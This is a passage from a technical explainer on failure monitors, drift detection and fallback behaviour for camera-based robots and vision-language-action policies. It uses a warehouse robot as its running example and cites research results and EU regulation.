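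These figures may somewhat overstate how well all the monitors perform. For each one, Römer and colleagues used the window length and threshold type with the best timestep-wise accuracy across the five tasks. Measuring that accuracy requires failed rollouts, and the calibration sets contained none, so they apparently chose these settings using the test data. The real-robot results also rest on few failures. FIPER flagged all ten in the rope task, which is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 74%.

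The alarm times don't show how often an alarm came soon enough to prevent a failure, because the measure doesn't record when each failure began. In the chair task, the average alarm came at about the sixth step. Runs were permitted 22 steps but lasted only eight on average, so the sixth step is late in an average run.

Raising an alarm when either score exceeds its threshold makes the monitor more sensitive. With a constant conformal threshold, this version flagged 93% of failures after 20% of the time limit, but it also flagged 57% of successes. Römer and colleagues suggest using this version where a failure could directly endanger people.

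### Sentinel and detectors for VLAs

Christopher Agia and colleagues presented an earlier monitor, Sentinel, in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024). It checks separately for *erratic* failures, in which the policy keeps changing its plan, and *task-progression* failures, in which the policy acts consistently but doesn't solve the task. Pushing steadily against a locked door would be a task-progression failure.

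To detect erratic failures, Sentinel uses STAC, which samples many plans at each decision and measures how much the distribution of the overlapping actions has changed since the previous decision. For task-progression failures, Sentinel uses a vision-language model to judge from images whether the robot is making progress. Agia and colleagues acknowledge that the two categories may not cover every failure and that Sentinel has no formal guarantee of detecting failures.

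The FIPER comparison included STAC but not the vision-language model, so it doesn't measure Sentinel as a whole. STAC flagged 9% of failures in the sorting task. A policy with several good options often changes its plans abruptly when it commits to one, even in a successful run. Such runs probably raised the calibration peaks, which made the threshold too high. Römer and colleagues also found that adding up a score over the whole run, as STAC originally does, detects failed runs mainly because they last longer.

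Sampling many plans per decision is slow because VLAs are large, so Seligmann and colleagues designed VLA-FAIL to avoid it. VLA-FAIL combines the Mahalanobis distance of the features just before the VLA's output layer with their overlap score, and raises an alarm if either exceeds its threshold. If each score has a false-alarm rate of 5%, the combined rate can be as high as 10%.

Seligmann and colleagues tested VLA-FAIL with two VLAs on six real tasks, with roughly 80 rollouts per policy, and measured the area under the *precision–recall curve*. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, recall is the share of failures flagged, and a perfect monitor scores 1. With the policy X-VLA, VLA-FAIL scored 0.86 on a block task and STAC scored 0.35, but on a task with cups VLA-FAIL scored 0.93 and STAC scored 0.98. VLA-FAIL combines two scores that each did poorly on some tasks, and the combination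 was more consistent. STAC was too slow to run live with 32 samples per decision, so they applied it to recorded runs.

SAFE, another detector for VLAs, is a probe trained on both successes and failures. To prepare it for changed conditions, *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) added runs with distracting objects, clutter and reworded instructions to its training and calibration data. On a real arm controlled by the VLA π0, this raised the *F1 score*, which combines precision and recall, from 0.41 to 0.54. But predicting failure for every run would have scored 0.73, because more than half the runs failed. With a second VLA, π0-FAST, the improved detector scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 for predicting failure for every run.

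### Limiting missed failures

Testers need failed rollouts to bound how often a monitor misses failures. By the formula from the section on pass marks, showing with 95% confidence that a monitor detects at least 90% of failures takes 29 failed rollouts, and the monitor must detect every failure. Showing at the same confidence that it detects at least 99% takes 299, again with every failure detected.

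For *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,180 simulated and real episodes and marked when each failure began. Their probe, VLA-TuG, learns mainly from the part of a failed run before that moment. They argue that later data teach a probe to recognize runs that have already failed, when it should learn to recognize runs that are about to fail.

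The method then searches for thresholds that satisfy both a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum share of failures flagged before they begin. When the tasks did not change, both limits held every time the method certified a threshold. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40–86% of certified cases, compared with 0–21% for other detectors. This is a large improvement, but the limit still failed in at least one certified case in seven, so it is not guaranteed to hold on new tasks.

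### Testing a monitor on unfamiliar shifts

Distribution shift can break the monitor as well as the policy. Mahato and Ren fitted their probe to runs in which a black rectangle hid part of the image. They measured its *AUROC*, here the probability that a step shortly before a failure scores higher than a step well before it. The probe reached 0.97 on occluded runs but only 0.69 when they shifted the image instead, where chance is 0.5. Even the 0.97 overstates how well the probe would do on new tasks and starting positions, because the fitting and test runs shared the same ones.

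Jadhav and colleagues replayed 434 recorded runs of four VLAs on real arms. A monitor fitted to one task had an AUROC of 0.62 on that task and 0.54 on another task with another version of the policy. Adjusting the threshold can't fix this, because it doesn't change which runs score highest.

The proposed method refits the monitor's last layer after every run, using only whether the run succeeded, and reached 0.66 after the switch. It also adjusts the threshold after each successful run, raising it by 0.045 if there was a false alarm and lowering it by 0.005 otherwise. These adjustments balance when one successful run in ten causes a false alarm, which was the target rate. Because the monitor can learn from a failure only after it has happened, the method is better suited to failures such as dropping a block than to collisions with people.

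One kind of change should be withheld from both the policy's training and the monitor's tuning. The warehouse robot's manufacturer could tune the monitor on dirty windows and dim light, fix the threshold, and then test it on the withheld change, such as steam from a cleaning machine. The test should also include harmless changes, such as repainted racks, and failures under ordinary conditions, because a monitor that detects only change will flag the racks and miss those failures.

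As Mahato and Ren recommend, the tester should use different runs, starting positions and random seeds for tuning and testing. Otherwise the monitor could score well by recognising a run used in tuning, as soiling detectors could with Valeo's images.

It also helps to compare the monitor with trivial baselines, such as one that always raises an alarm or one that measures only elapsed time. Failed runs in simulation often continue until the time limit, so elapsed time can separate them from successes. On one group of tasks, Jadhav and colleagues found that elapsed time alone would have flagged every failure with a 10% false-alarm rate. When they compared runs only up to the length of the shortest success, elapsed time did no better than chance.

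Finally, the tester has to decide how late an alarm can be and still count. In the surgical-robot study, a failure counts as detected if the score is above the threshold at or after the moment the failure begins. Podolinsky and colleagues require the alarm by that moment, so they would not count a later one. For the warehouse robot, the deadline is the same 2.1 m mark as for the dirt alarm.

### Can any detector cover every unfamiliar input?

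For a monitor that judges single images, a short argument rules this out. Let p be the distribution of familiar images, q the distribution of new ones, and A the set of images that trigger an alarm. The *total variation distance*, TV(p, q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to any one set of images. It follows that

q(A) ≤ p(A) + TV(p, q)

Here q(A) is the detection rate and p(A) is the false-alarm rate. If TV is 0.1, a monitor with 5% false alarms can detect at most 15% of the new images. Under concept shift, TV is zero, so no image monitor can do better than chance. Statistics gathered over weeks can reveal smaller differences, but too late to protect the first person in the robot's path.

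Even a large difference between the images doesn't help if it doesn't change the score. Engineers must choose the features before seeing the new images, and features always discard some information. If the network gives a worker in a dark coat nearly the same features as the dark rack behind them, no measure of distance between features will separate the two.

A robot doesn't need to detect everything unfamiliar. A warehouse robot can ignore a repainted wall, but it needs a monitor that raises an alarm when its person detector is likely to miss someone within stopping distance, on known floors and at known speeds. Testers can create many such cases with mannequins, dark coats and lamps, and count how many the monitor catches. The resulting claim covers only the named conditions, but it can be tested, unlike a claim about all unfamiliar inputs.

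That reply works for the conditions on the list, but a manufacturer that ties a monitor to one task has to test it again after retraining the policy. The performance of the monitor that Jadhav and colleagues tested fell almost to chance after the task and the policy changed. The monitor's results also hold only inside the robot's operating conditions, and Hodge and colleagues note that it is difficult to recognise when a system has left them in complex environments.

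Kim and colleagues describe intervention triggered by uncertainty as immature. They also distinguish between formal guarantees, statistical evidence and empirical evidence. By this classification, a conformal threshold gives statistical evidence about false alarms in familiar conditions, but the evidence about missed failures in new conditions is still empirical.

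## How is slow drift found after the robot is in use?

A year after delivery, a warehouse robot's camera window has a haze of fine scratches and its camera mount has sagged by a degree. The warehouse has installed dimmer lamps and stocks darker goods, and the manufacturer has sent out four software updates. Each image looked much like the one before, so a monitor that checks each image or rollout against a fixed threshold may never have raised an alarm. But the person detector used to find a mannequin at 6 m and now finds it only within 2.5 m, and the robot needs 2.1 m to stop.

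Engineers find slow drift by comparing hundreds of images at once. Two images from a healthy robot already differ a great deal, which hides a small change, but these ordinary differences largely average out over a large set.

### Comparing this week with a reference

The engineer first stores a reference sample, such as 500 images from the weeks after the robot passed its tests. *Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots* (2026), a preprint that specifies an independent monitor for robots but reports no experiments, warns that a reference recorded while a machine is starting up can silently disable a check. A reference taken through an already hazy window would have a similar effect, since later haze would look normal.

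For a single feature, such as the contrast ratio from the section on blocked cameras, the engineer can use the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test*. Let F_ref(v) be the share of reference images with a contrast of v or less, and F_new(v) the same share for this week. The test uses the largest gap between the two:

D = max over v of |F_ref(v) − F_new(v)|

If 50% of the reference images and 60% of this week's images have a contrast of 0.30 or less, and the gap is no larger at any other contrast value, then D is 0.10. With 500 independent images in each sample, D exceeds 0.086 by chance only 5% of the time, so the test flags the week.

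Testing many features creates more chances for a false alarm. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared ways of detecting shifts in image data, and several of their methods reduced each image to 32 numbers. With 32 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 81%. They therefore divided the 5% by the number of tests (the *Bonferroni correction*). With this correction, the gap for the warehouse robot would have to reach 0.12, and the change in contrast would no longer count.

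The *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) tests all the features together. It uses a similarity κ(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical images and approaches 0 as their features differ more. The constant σ sets how quickly it falls. Then

MMD² = (average κ within the reference) + (average κ within the new sample) − 2 × (average κ between the two)

If those averages are 0.40, 0.42 and 0.38, MMD² is 0.06. To judge whether that is large, the engineer pools the images, then randomly splits them into two groups and recalculates MMD² a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give 0.06 or more, the samples probably differ. MMD can detect a change in how features vary together, which tests on each feature separately miss, but it requires comparing about half a million pairs for 1,000 images.

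In experiments by Rabanser and colleagues on handwritten digits and small photographs, tests on the outputs of an already trained classifier worked best overall. The equivalent for the warehouse robot would be to compare the person detector's confidence scores on old and new images. This can miss a shift if the detector gives both sets the same scores.

Both tests assume independent images, so the engineer should take one every few minutes and compare images from the same hours of the day. With 100,000 images on each side, a gap of 0.006 is statistically significant but probably harmless, so the engineer has to decide beforehand how large a gap deserves attention. If the reference is too small, the test can miss a real change. When Jadhav and colleagues replayed recorded robot runs, their MMD test needed 30 runs as a reference, but the task changed after 15, so the reference mixed old and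 new conditions. The test detected the change for only one of four policies.

### Adding up small changes

A weekly test starts afresh each time, so it can overlook a drift that is too small to show in any one week. A *CUSUM chart*, short for cumulative sum, carries the evidence forward. Each day the engineer calculates a standardised score z_t, which is the day's loss of contrast relative to the reference average, divided by the usual day-to-day standard deviation. The chart starts at zero and follows

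S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k)

The allowance k keeps ordinary variation from building up. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard rule, which sets k at half the smallest shift worth catching quickly. For a shift of half a standard deviation, k is 0.25. Daily scores of 0.9, −0.2, 0.6, 1.1 and 0.1 then give totals of 0.65, 0.20, 0.55, 1.40 and 1.25. None of these scores is unusual on its own, but if scores like these continue, the total will eventually pass the alarm level h.

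*Siegmund's approximation* gives the average number of days until the alarm, for independent and normally distributed scores with average δ:

days ≈ [e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1] / (2Δ²), with Δ = δ − k and b = h + 1.166

With h = 5, b is 6.166. If nothing has changed, δ is 0 and Δ is −0.25, which gives a false alarm about every 142 days. After a shift of half a standard deviation, Δ is +0.25 and the alarm comes after about 17 days.

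| Alarm level h | Days to catch the shift | Days between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 | 77 |
| 5 | 17 | 142 |
| 6 | 21 | 251 |
| 8 | 29 | 738 |
| 10 | 37 | 2,074 |

Raising the level from 5 to 8 delays detection by another 12 days but makes false alarms about five times rarer. Level 5 may be fine for one robot, but an operator with 50 robots would get a false alarm roughly every three days at level 5 and every 15 days at level 8. An alarm that went off whenever a single day was more than three standard deviations above average would have about the same false-alarm rate as level 8, but it would take 161 days on average to catch the shift instead of 29.

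The trade-off is less clear-cut on real data. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical risk models, used a CUSUM chart to look for 48 artificial shifts in hospital data. At an alarm level of six standard deviations, it caught 40 of them and raised 27 false alarms. None of the three levels tried caught every shift. The average delay also excluded missed shifts, which makes the stricter levels look better than they are. The study recommends no default level because the choice depends on what false-alarm rate is tolerable and on data from the place of use.

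The figure of 142 days between false alarms also depends on an accurate reference average. Average contrast estimated from 30 days has a standard error of about 0.18 standard deviations. If the estimate is too high by that much, healthy days look like a loss and false alarms come about every 50 days. An estimate that is too low by the same amount hides part of a real loss, so the chart takes 29 days to detect the shift instead of 17. Real days are also not independent. A wet week can bring several hazy days in a row, which makes false alarms more frequent than the formula predicts.

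Franck and colleagues point out that many drift-detection programs replace the fixed reference with the average of all observations so far. This works better for detecting a sudden jump than a window that slowly hazes over, because the haze gradually becomes part of the average.

### Repainted walls and worn grippers

Checking whether the images have changed is a poor way to tell whether the robot is still safe. When Jadhav and colleagues recoloured the walls in a group of simulated tasks, one policy's failure rate rose only from 12% to 15%. When they cut the friction of the gripper's fingers to 3% of normal to imitate wear, the policy failed 38% of the time, although the wear did not show in the images. A test for changes in the images could flag the recoloured walls but miss the worn fingers. It would also miss the calibration faults in LIBERO-RIG.

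In those experiments, a monitor that was automatically refitted to recent runs whenever the MMD test raised a drift alarm predicted failures less well than one that never changed, in all six groups of simulated tasks. In the group used to design the method, the alarm typically came 17 runs late. A drift alarm is better treated as a reason to measure the robot's performance than as a trigger for refitting the monitor automatically.

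### Measuring performance without labels

Measuring performance normally requires the correct answer for each image, and nobody labels a working robot's video. The success or failure of each delivery provides a label without manual work, but a successful delivery doesn't show that the robot detected everyone it passed.

The detector's confidence is not a safe substitute for true labels. Franck and colleagues trained a network to distinguish vehicles from animals in small photographs and compared its confidence with the true labels on 10,000 test images. On their fitted curve, when the network was 99% confident that an image showed a vehicle, the real frequency was about 66%. They could correct the scores and use a CUSUM chart to detect when the correction stops working, but both steps need true labels.

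Fixed test targets are an inexpensive way to check the robot's output against known answers. The operator can put a printed pattern beside the charging dock and a mannequin at the end of a quiet aisle. With a 90-degree lens and an image 640 pixels wide, a camera that sags by one degree moves the pattern by about 6 pixels. The operator can use the mannequin to measure how far away the detector first finds a person. If that distance starts at 6 m and shrinks by 10 cm a week, it will reach the 2.1 m limit after 39 weeks, so maintenance staff have months to act. But this test will miss problems caused by new uniforms or darker stock, because the mannequin always wears the same coat in the same light. The manufacturer must also keep images of the mannequin out of any later training data, or the network may simply learn to recognise that mannequin in that place.

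Scheduled re-tests vary more of the conditions but take more work. Thirty approaches a month without a failure only rule out failure rates above 9.5%. Showing a rate below 1% takes about 300 approaches, or ten such months. Pooling those months assumes that the robot did not change during them, which is what the re-tests were meant to check.

A second sensor allows a daily check. If a laser scanner tracks 400 moving, person-sized objects a day and the camera network normally fails to label 2% of them as people, chance makes that share vary by about 0.7 percentage points from day to day. A CUSUM chart with the settings above would detect a rise from 2% to 2.35% in about 17 days. The comparison doesn't show which sensor has changed, and it fails if dust degrades both.

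The most direct check is for people to label a random sample of images. If workers appear in one image in 200, finding 299 images with workers means looking through about 60,000. The scanner can pick out images likely to show workers, but the sample then leaves out anyone the scanner missed. Rabanser and colleagues suggest training a second network to tell new images from reference images, then having people label those it most confidently classifies as new. If the original model does badly on those images, the shift is probably harmful. Because they are the least familiar images, the error rate on them overstates the everyday error rate.

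### What long runs have recorded

Published robot tests tend to be short compared with the time a lens takes to haze over. *Habilis-β* (2026), which presents a VLA for long operation, has the robot repeat a task, typically for an hour, and counts how often a person has to step in. A test of that length can reveal errors that build up from one cycle to the next, but it is too short to reveal a loosening mount. The real-arm recordings that Jadhav and colleagues replayed test only a switch of task and policy, not gradual wear.

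The clearest example of drift in a deployed system comes from software without a camera. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) describes an update to the servers behind a parking service. Processor load had stayed between 22% and 52%, but after the update it swung between zero and nearly 100%. Three drift detectors had to agree before the system raised an alarm, which took about ten minutes. The alarm correctly detected a change but did not show a fault, because the update was meant to change how the service scheduled its work.

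None of these studies follows a camera-based robot through months of ordinary work. Operators therefore have to collect data on site to learn how fast windows haze or how much contrast normally varies between Monday and Friday.

### Monitoring after sale

The AI Act requires manufacturers to monitor high-risk systems after sale. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX* defines this as collecting and reviewing experience from systems in use to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. The manufacturer must include a written monitoring plan in its technical documentation. The Commission was originally going to prescribe a template for the plan, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced that with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027.

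This duty does not apply directly to the warehouse robot, because the Omnibus exempted machinery from most of the AI Act. The delegated acts due to apply by 2 August 2028 must also reflect the Act's articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Until they apply, nothing in the AI Act requires the robot's maker to look for drift.

For products such as surgical robots, which stayed under the full Act, the starting date is debatable. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for monitoring and incident reporting. But the amended Article 111 seems to exempt systems sold before the main high-risk rules start in 2028, unless their design later changes significantly.

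### When does an update need a new assessment?

Under the AI Act, a *substantial modification* requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure by which a manufacturer shows that its product meets the law. A substantial modification is either a change of intended purpose or a change after sale that affects compliance and that the manufacturer did not plan for in the original assessment. Retraining with new data is not always a substantial modification, because a manufacturer can describe a yearly retraining in advance, with limits and tests, and have the plan assessed along with the robot. Compliance Kit's *Substantial Modification (EU AI Act)*, a vendor's glossary, lists such retraining as an example, but this does not hold as a general rule.

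The Machinery Regulation has its own definition of substantial modification. It covers unplanned changes, including digital ones, that create a new hazard or increase an existing risk and require certain additional protective measures. Both this regulation and the AI Act leave the manufacturer to judge most updates. In June 2026, CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) noted that the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on substantial modification.

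Robots that keep learning after deployment are harder to fit into these definitions. *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (2026) describes a ground vehicle that had learned a route over open grass and then met dense weeds with only a narrow opening. It found a way through, checked the new behaviour and stored it without human help. Two vehicles of the same model could soon behave differently without either having received an update that anyone could assess. Before selling such a robot, the manufacturer would have to get an assessment of the limits on what it may learn.

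An update that needs no new legal assessment can still affect safety. According to Prighter's *Recital 39*, a security update is generally not a substantial modification under the Cyber Resilience Act, a parallel EU law, if it lowers the cybersecurity risk and leaves the product's purpose unchanged. If such an update slows image processing, the warehouse robot travels further before it brakes.

After each update, the manufacturer therefore has to work out which earlier test results still hold. Repeating every test would take weeks, but without any retesting the manufacturer would have evidence only about the robot as it was before the update. Which tests to repeat depends on what the update can affect, as in this illustrative plan for the warehouse robot.

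| Change | What it can affect | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Security patch | Processing time | Delay, stopping distance, frozen-frame check |
| New type of camera window | Light reaching the lens | Dirt, water and glare tests |
| Camera remounted | Viewing angle | Calibration, detection distance |
| Person detector retrained | Any detection | All detection and stopping tests, and every monitor that uses the network |
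| Monitor threshold changed | Alarms | Missed failures, false alarms, time to alert |
| Move to another warehouse | Operating conditions | Comparison with the tested conditions, then tests of any new ones |

Retraining has the longest list because all of a network's weights contribute to its outputs, so improving detection in dim light can cause new misses elsewhere. An easy first step is to run the old and new networks on the same stored images. Suppose the old network missed 50 people out of 10,000 and the new one misses 40. The new network misses fewer people overall, but 25 of those 40 may be people the old one detected. The manufacturer should check what those 25 have in common before releasing the update.

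Updates also affect the drift checks. If the reference consists of the old network's confidence scores, the new network's scores may differ even when the warehouse hasn't changed. The manufacturer should therefore store the reference images and run them through each new version. Restarting the CUSUM chart at zero after an update also erases the evidence it has collected. With an update every two weeks, a chart that needs 17 days on average to reach the alarm level would often restart before it got there. Measurements that don't involve the network, such as contrast and the position of the pattern at the dock, can continue on the same chart across versions.

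## What should a robot do when it can no longer trust its cameras?

An alarm from the warehouse robot's monitor protects people only if the robot responds sensibly. Hodge and colleagues expect developers to plan the immediate response to each alert, and the later repair, before the robot goes into use. The robot can slow down, rely on other sensors, adapt its policy, retreat to a safer place, stop, or ask a person for help. These responses are listed roughly from least to most disruptive to its job. How far down the list it has to go depends on how much free floor is ahead and how long the fault went unnoticed.

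### How much clear floor does it need?

When the camera fails, the robot still knows that a certain length of aisle was empty in the last good image, and it has to stop within that length. Suppose it drives at speed v, brakes at a constant rate a, and takes τ seconds in total to notice the fault and apply the brakes. Its stopping distance is

d = v·τ + v²/(2a)

The robot drives at 1.5 m/s and decelerates at 1.5 m/s², rather than the 1 m/s² used in the section on pass marks. If it detects the fault in 0.5 seconds and starts braking 0.1 seconds later, it travels 0.9 m before braking and 0.75 m while braking, a total of 1.65 m. If detection takes 2 seconds, the total is 3.9 m.

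A person may also be walking towards it. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, give 1.6 m/s as the walking speed that ISO 13855, the standard on placing protective devices, fixes for such calculations. The person keeps walking until the robot stands still, which takes τ + v/a seconds. With w for the walking speed, the gap has to be at least

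G = v·τ + v²/(2a) + w·(τ + v/a)

With the quick detector, the robot needs 1.6 seconds to stop. The person covers 2.56 m in that time, and the gap has to be 4.2 m. With the slow detector, the gap has to be 8.9 m. Neither gap includes a safety margin.

Solving the same equation for v gives the highest safe speed for a known gap and delay:

v = √[(aτ + w)² + 2a(G − wτ)] − (aτ + w)

The table applies it to 5 m of clear floor, with 0.1 seconds to react.

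| Time to notice the fault | Highest speed if the person stands still | Highest speed if the person walks towards the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 3.08 m/s | 1.79 m/s |
| 1 s | 2.56 m/s | 1.25 m/s |
| 2 s | 1.84 m/s | 0.49 m/s |
| 3 s | 1.40 m/s | 0.01 m/s |

If the robot takes 3 seconds to notice the fault, the person has walked almost the whole 5 m before it reacts, so driving more slowly hardly helps. To keep its normal speed of 1.5 m/s, the robot has to notice the fault within about three-quarters of a second. Even its slowest detection must meet that limit, and a late alert like those in the Tesla crashes would exceed it.

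### Slowing down and using other sensors

Once the robot has noticed the fault, it can set its speed according to how far away it can still detect people. If mud covers only one side of the window, the robot may still be able to drive slowly using the clean side. If the camera is completely blind, driving slowly makes contact milder but doesn't by itself prevent it. At 0.3 m/s, the robot stops within 6 cm if it reacts within 0.1 seconds, so a soft bumper 6 cm deep could stop it before anything hard touches a person's leg.

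A laser scanner allows a higher speed. If it reliably finds people up to 3 m away and the robot brakes 0.2 seconds after they come into range, the speed limit from the formula is 1.5 m/s, even with someone walking towards the robot. The robot could then keep its normal speed. If dust cuts the scanner's range to 2 m, the limit falls to about 1 m/s. The manufacturer also has to know what the scanner misses. Many scanners measure a single flat slice near the floor, so they can miss a forklift's raised forks above it.

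### Adapting the policy while it works

A robot arm that loses part of its view may still be able to finish its task. *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, October 2026) presents SALT, a method that adjusts a policy during a run without information about what has gone wrong with the image.

SALT uses actions that the policy planned but never carried out. In the simulated tests, the SmolVLA policy planned 50 actions at a time and carried out eight, so the other 42 overlapped with the next plan. If the camera's view blurs between the two plans, the leftover actions still come from a clear image. SALT treats them as correct and adjusts 2,560 scaling factors inside the policy to bring its plan from the blurred image closer to the earlier plan. It repeats this at every new plan, using the leftover actions from the previous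 corrected plan.

Lee and colleagues ran ten long LIBERO tasks in which blur or fog set in partway through and stayed. SALT raised SmolVLA's completion rate from 43.9% to 53.2% and GR00T N1.7's from 58.7% to 66.0%. On a real arm, the team blurred or fogged the video, switched off the lights, or put a mesh over the overhead camera. SALT raised average task progress there from 0.49 to 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1.

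The gain looks smaller when only completed tasks count. The published counts, summed over three tasks and four disruptions, are 21 completed trials out of 240 without SALT and 47 with it. Without any disruption, the unadapted policy completed 30 of 60. The arm paused for three seconds while the operator applied each of the two physical disruptions, so those trials don't show how it copes with a sudden loss of view during a movement.

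SALT also has to detect when to start. With SmolVLA, it started needlessly in 26.5% of undisturbed runs, but success fell only from 71.5% to 70.5%. With GR00T, it never started in about a quarter of the disturbed runs, most of them with motion blur or fog. Each update also takes time. On a data-centre processor, planning with SmolVLA took 135 milliseconds without an update and 559 with one. The warehouse robot would travel 64 cm in the extra 424 milliseconds.

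When the images were corrupted from the start, SALT had no clear-view plan to copy, and success stayed at about 33%. Its dependence on an earlier plan also makes it unsuitable for protecting people. If a worker steps into the aisle just after mud hits the lens, the earlier plan leads straight through where they are standing, and SALT would pull the policy back towards it. A manufacturer could use SALT to save more deliveries, but only with a separate protective stop that doesn't depend on the camera.

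### Handing over to a simpler controller

That separate protection can be a much simpler program. Engineers can prove little about how a policy with billions of weights will behave, but they can analyse a short program that brakes in a straight line and test it at every speed and load. The robot drives with the learned policy, but switches to the simple program before it reaches a state from which that program could no longer stop it safely.

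A supervising program on the warehouse robot could check ten times a second whether the robot, if it braked now, would stop within the floor that the last good image showed to be clear, allowing for someone walking towards it. With 5 m of clear floor and a speed of 1.5 m/s, each good image lets the policy drive for another three-quarters of a second. If no further good image arrives in that time, the simple controller brakes, even if no alarm has been raised. The program does need a reliable way to check that an image is good, since a frozen frame can look perfect.

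*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) applies a similar check to every action. The system generates 8 or 16 candidate movements, and a learned model predicts how likely each is to cause a collision or advance the task. Fixed rules about the robot's shape, joint limits and braking distance then remove any movement that breaks them. The learned model can reorder the remaining movements but cannot restore one that the rules removed.

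In simulated household tasks, adding the learned ranking raised success by 7 percentage points over the fixed rules alone, and the rate of missed collisions in its predictions fell from 21% to 14%. That remaining 14% is a good reason to leave the final decision to the rules. But the rules depend on an estimate of which space is free, and Zhong and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover sensor blind spots. If the estimate comes from the muddy camera, the rules may permit a movement into someone.

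When no permitted movement remains, the robot takes four steps in a fixed order. It stops, reverses to the last place where it had a permitted movement, searches again with more candidate movements, and finally asks a human operator to take over. The paper describes this as trying each step until one succeeds. If that were literally true, the robot would never get past the first step, because a safe stop is supposed to be available at all times. The later steps are presumably for getting it moving again.

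### Where to retreat

A robot may need to move a little further if it is in a bad place to stop, such as a fire exit or a forklift lane, but it then has to move when its information is least reliable.

In San Francisco in October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as its software required after certain collisions, and dragged her about six metres. Cruise told the US regulator in its recall notice that the software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. Pulling over is a reasonable fallback after a scrape along the door, but here it caused further injury, and staying put would have been safer. After any contact, a robot should have positive evidence that nobody is under it or caught on it before it moves, and not seeing anyone on camera is not enough.

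Two research systems use *foundation models*, large models trained on very broad data, to choose a fallback that suits the situation. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) describes AESOP, a system built for a package-delivery drone. An object detector lists what the camera shows, and a small language model compares the list with stored descriptions of ordinary flights. If the scene is unusual, a larger language model decides whether the drone should carry on or use one of several prepared fallbacks, such as landing in a field.

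The larger model takes seconds to respond. Until it does, AESOP's controller allows only movements from which the drone can still reach every available fallback, which usually slows the drone down. Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone will reach the chosen fallback within a fixed time if the model responds within the delay they assumed.

In 500 simulated scenarios, AESOP always reached the place that the language model had chosen. A planner that kept a fallback ready but ignored the time the model took to decide succeeded in 23% of cases, and one that started planning only after the decision succeeded in 15%. The comparison shows that a robot has to allow for this delay. The success rate doesn't measure whether the model chose well, because a drone that reached a badly chosen field would still count as a success.

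A separate test used written descriptions of unusual scenes around an air taxi to measure the decisions. GPT-4, told to reason in steps, was right in 90% of cases and missed 11% of the dangerous ones. But in the hardware measurements it took 18.9 seconds on average to answer, while the simulation had assumed at most 1.5 seconds. The real drone used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which answered in 3.1 seconds but was right in only 77% of the written cases. Newer models may be both faster and more accurate. Sinha and colleagues leave for later work the question of what the robot should do if the answer comes too late.

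*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents FORTRESS, a system that does most of its reasoning before an alarm. It regularly uses a vision-language model to locate possible retreats in the current image, such as empty flat roofs, and stores their coordinates. Another model lists likely dangers, such as "near human" or "high temperature". After an alarm, FORTRESS plans a path to a stored retreat and avoids places whose description is too similar to one of those dangers.

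On the drone's own computer, finding retreats took 5.8 seconds and listing dangers took 3.7 to 15.7 seconds, but the drone did both before the alarm. After the alarm, checking a description took about 0.01 seconds and planning the path took 1.3 seconds. The warehouse robot would travel almost 2 m in that time, so it should brake while it plans.

In a driving simulator adapted for drones, FORTRESS found a safe path to a roof in over 90% of cases. In the rest, all the roofs had something unsafe on them. These tests began after an alarm had gone off, so they did not measure how often a monitor would have raised one.

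Ganai and colleagues also tested how well FORTRESS recognises danger, using data from a four-legged robot in a room under construction. With the best of three text models in the main comparison, it flagged 82% of the dangerous scenes and wrongly flagged 2% of the safe ones. With the other two, it flagged only 51% and 59% of the dangerous scenes. One of those two had been the best on boats, so a developer can't rely on a model's results from another setting. OpenAI's o4-mini, asked directly about each scene, flagged every dangerous one but also 30% of the safe ones, and took several seconds per answer.

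Both systems need a camera image that an object detector can interpret. They can help when a clear image shows something strange, but mud on the lens would take away their main input. FORTRESS would still have its stored retreats, though it couldn't check whether someone had since walked onto the roof.

### Three ways to stop

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories.

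| Category | What happens | Effect on the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The control system cuts power to the motors at once | Spring-loaded brakes clamp, or the robot coasts if it has none |
| 1 | The motors brake the machine under control, then lose power | The robot slows at a planned rate and cannot start again by itself |
| 2 | The motors brake the machine under control and keep their power | The robot holds its position and can move off quickly |

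A category 0 stop has the fewest parts that can fail, because it needs no working software once the power is off. But if the brakes clamp at full speed, a robot carrying a tall load may tip it onto someone. Category 1 is usually the better choice when a camera is blinded, because the motors and their controller still work. A category 2 stop loses less time after a brief fault, but something has to check that the robot stays still while powered. The standard permits only categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops.

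### When cutting the power makes the robot fall

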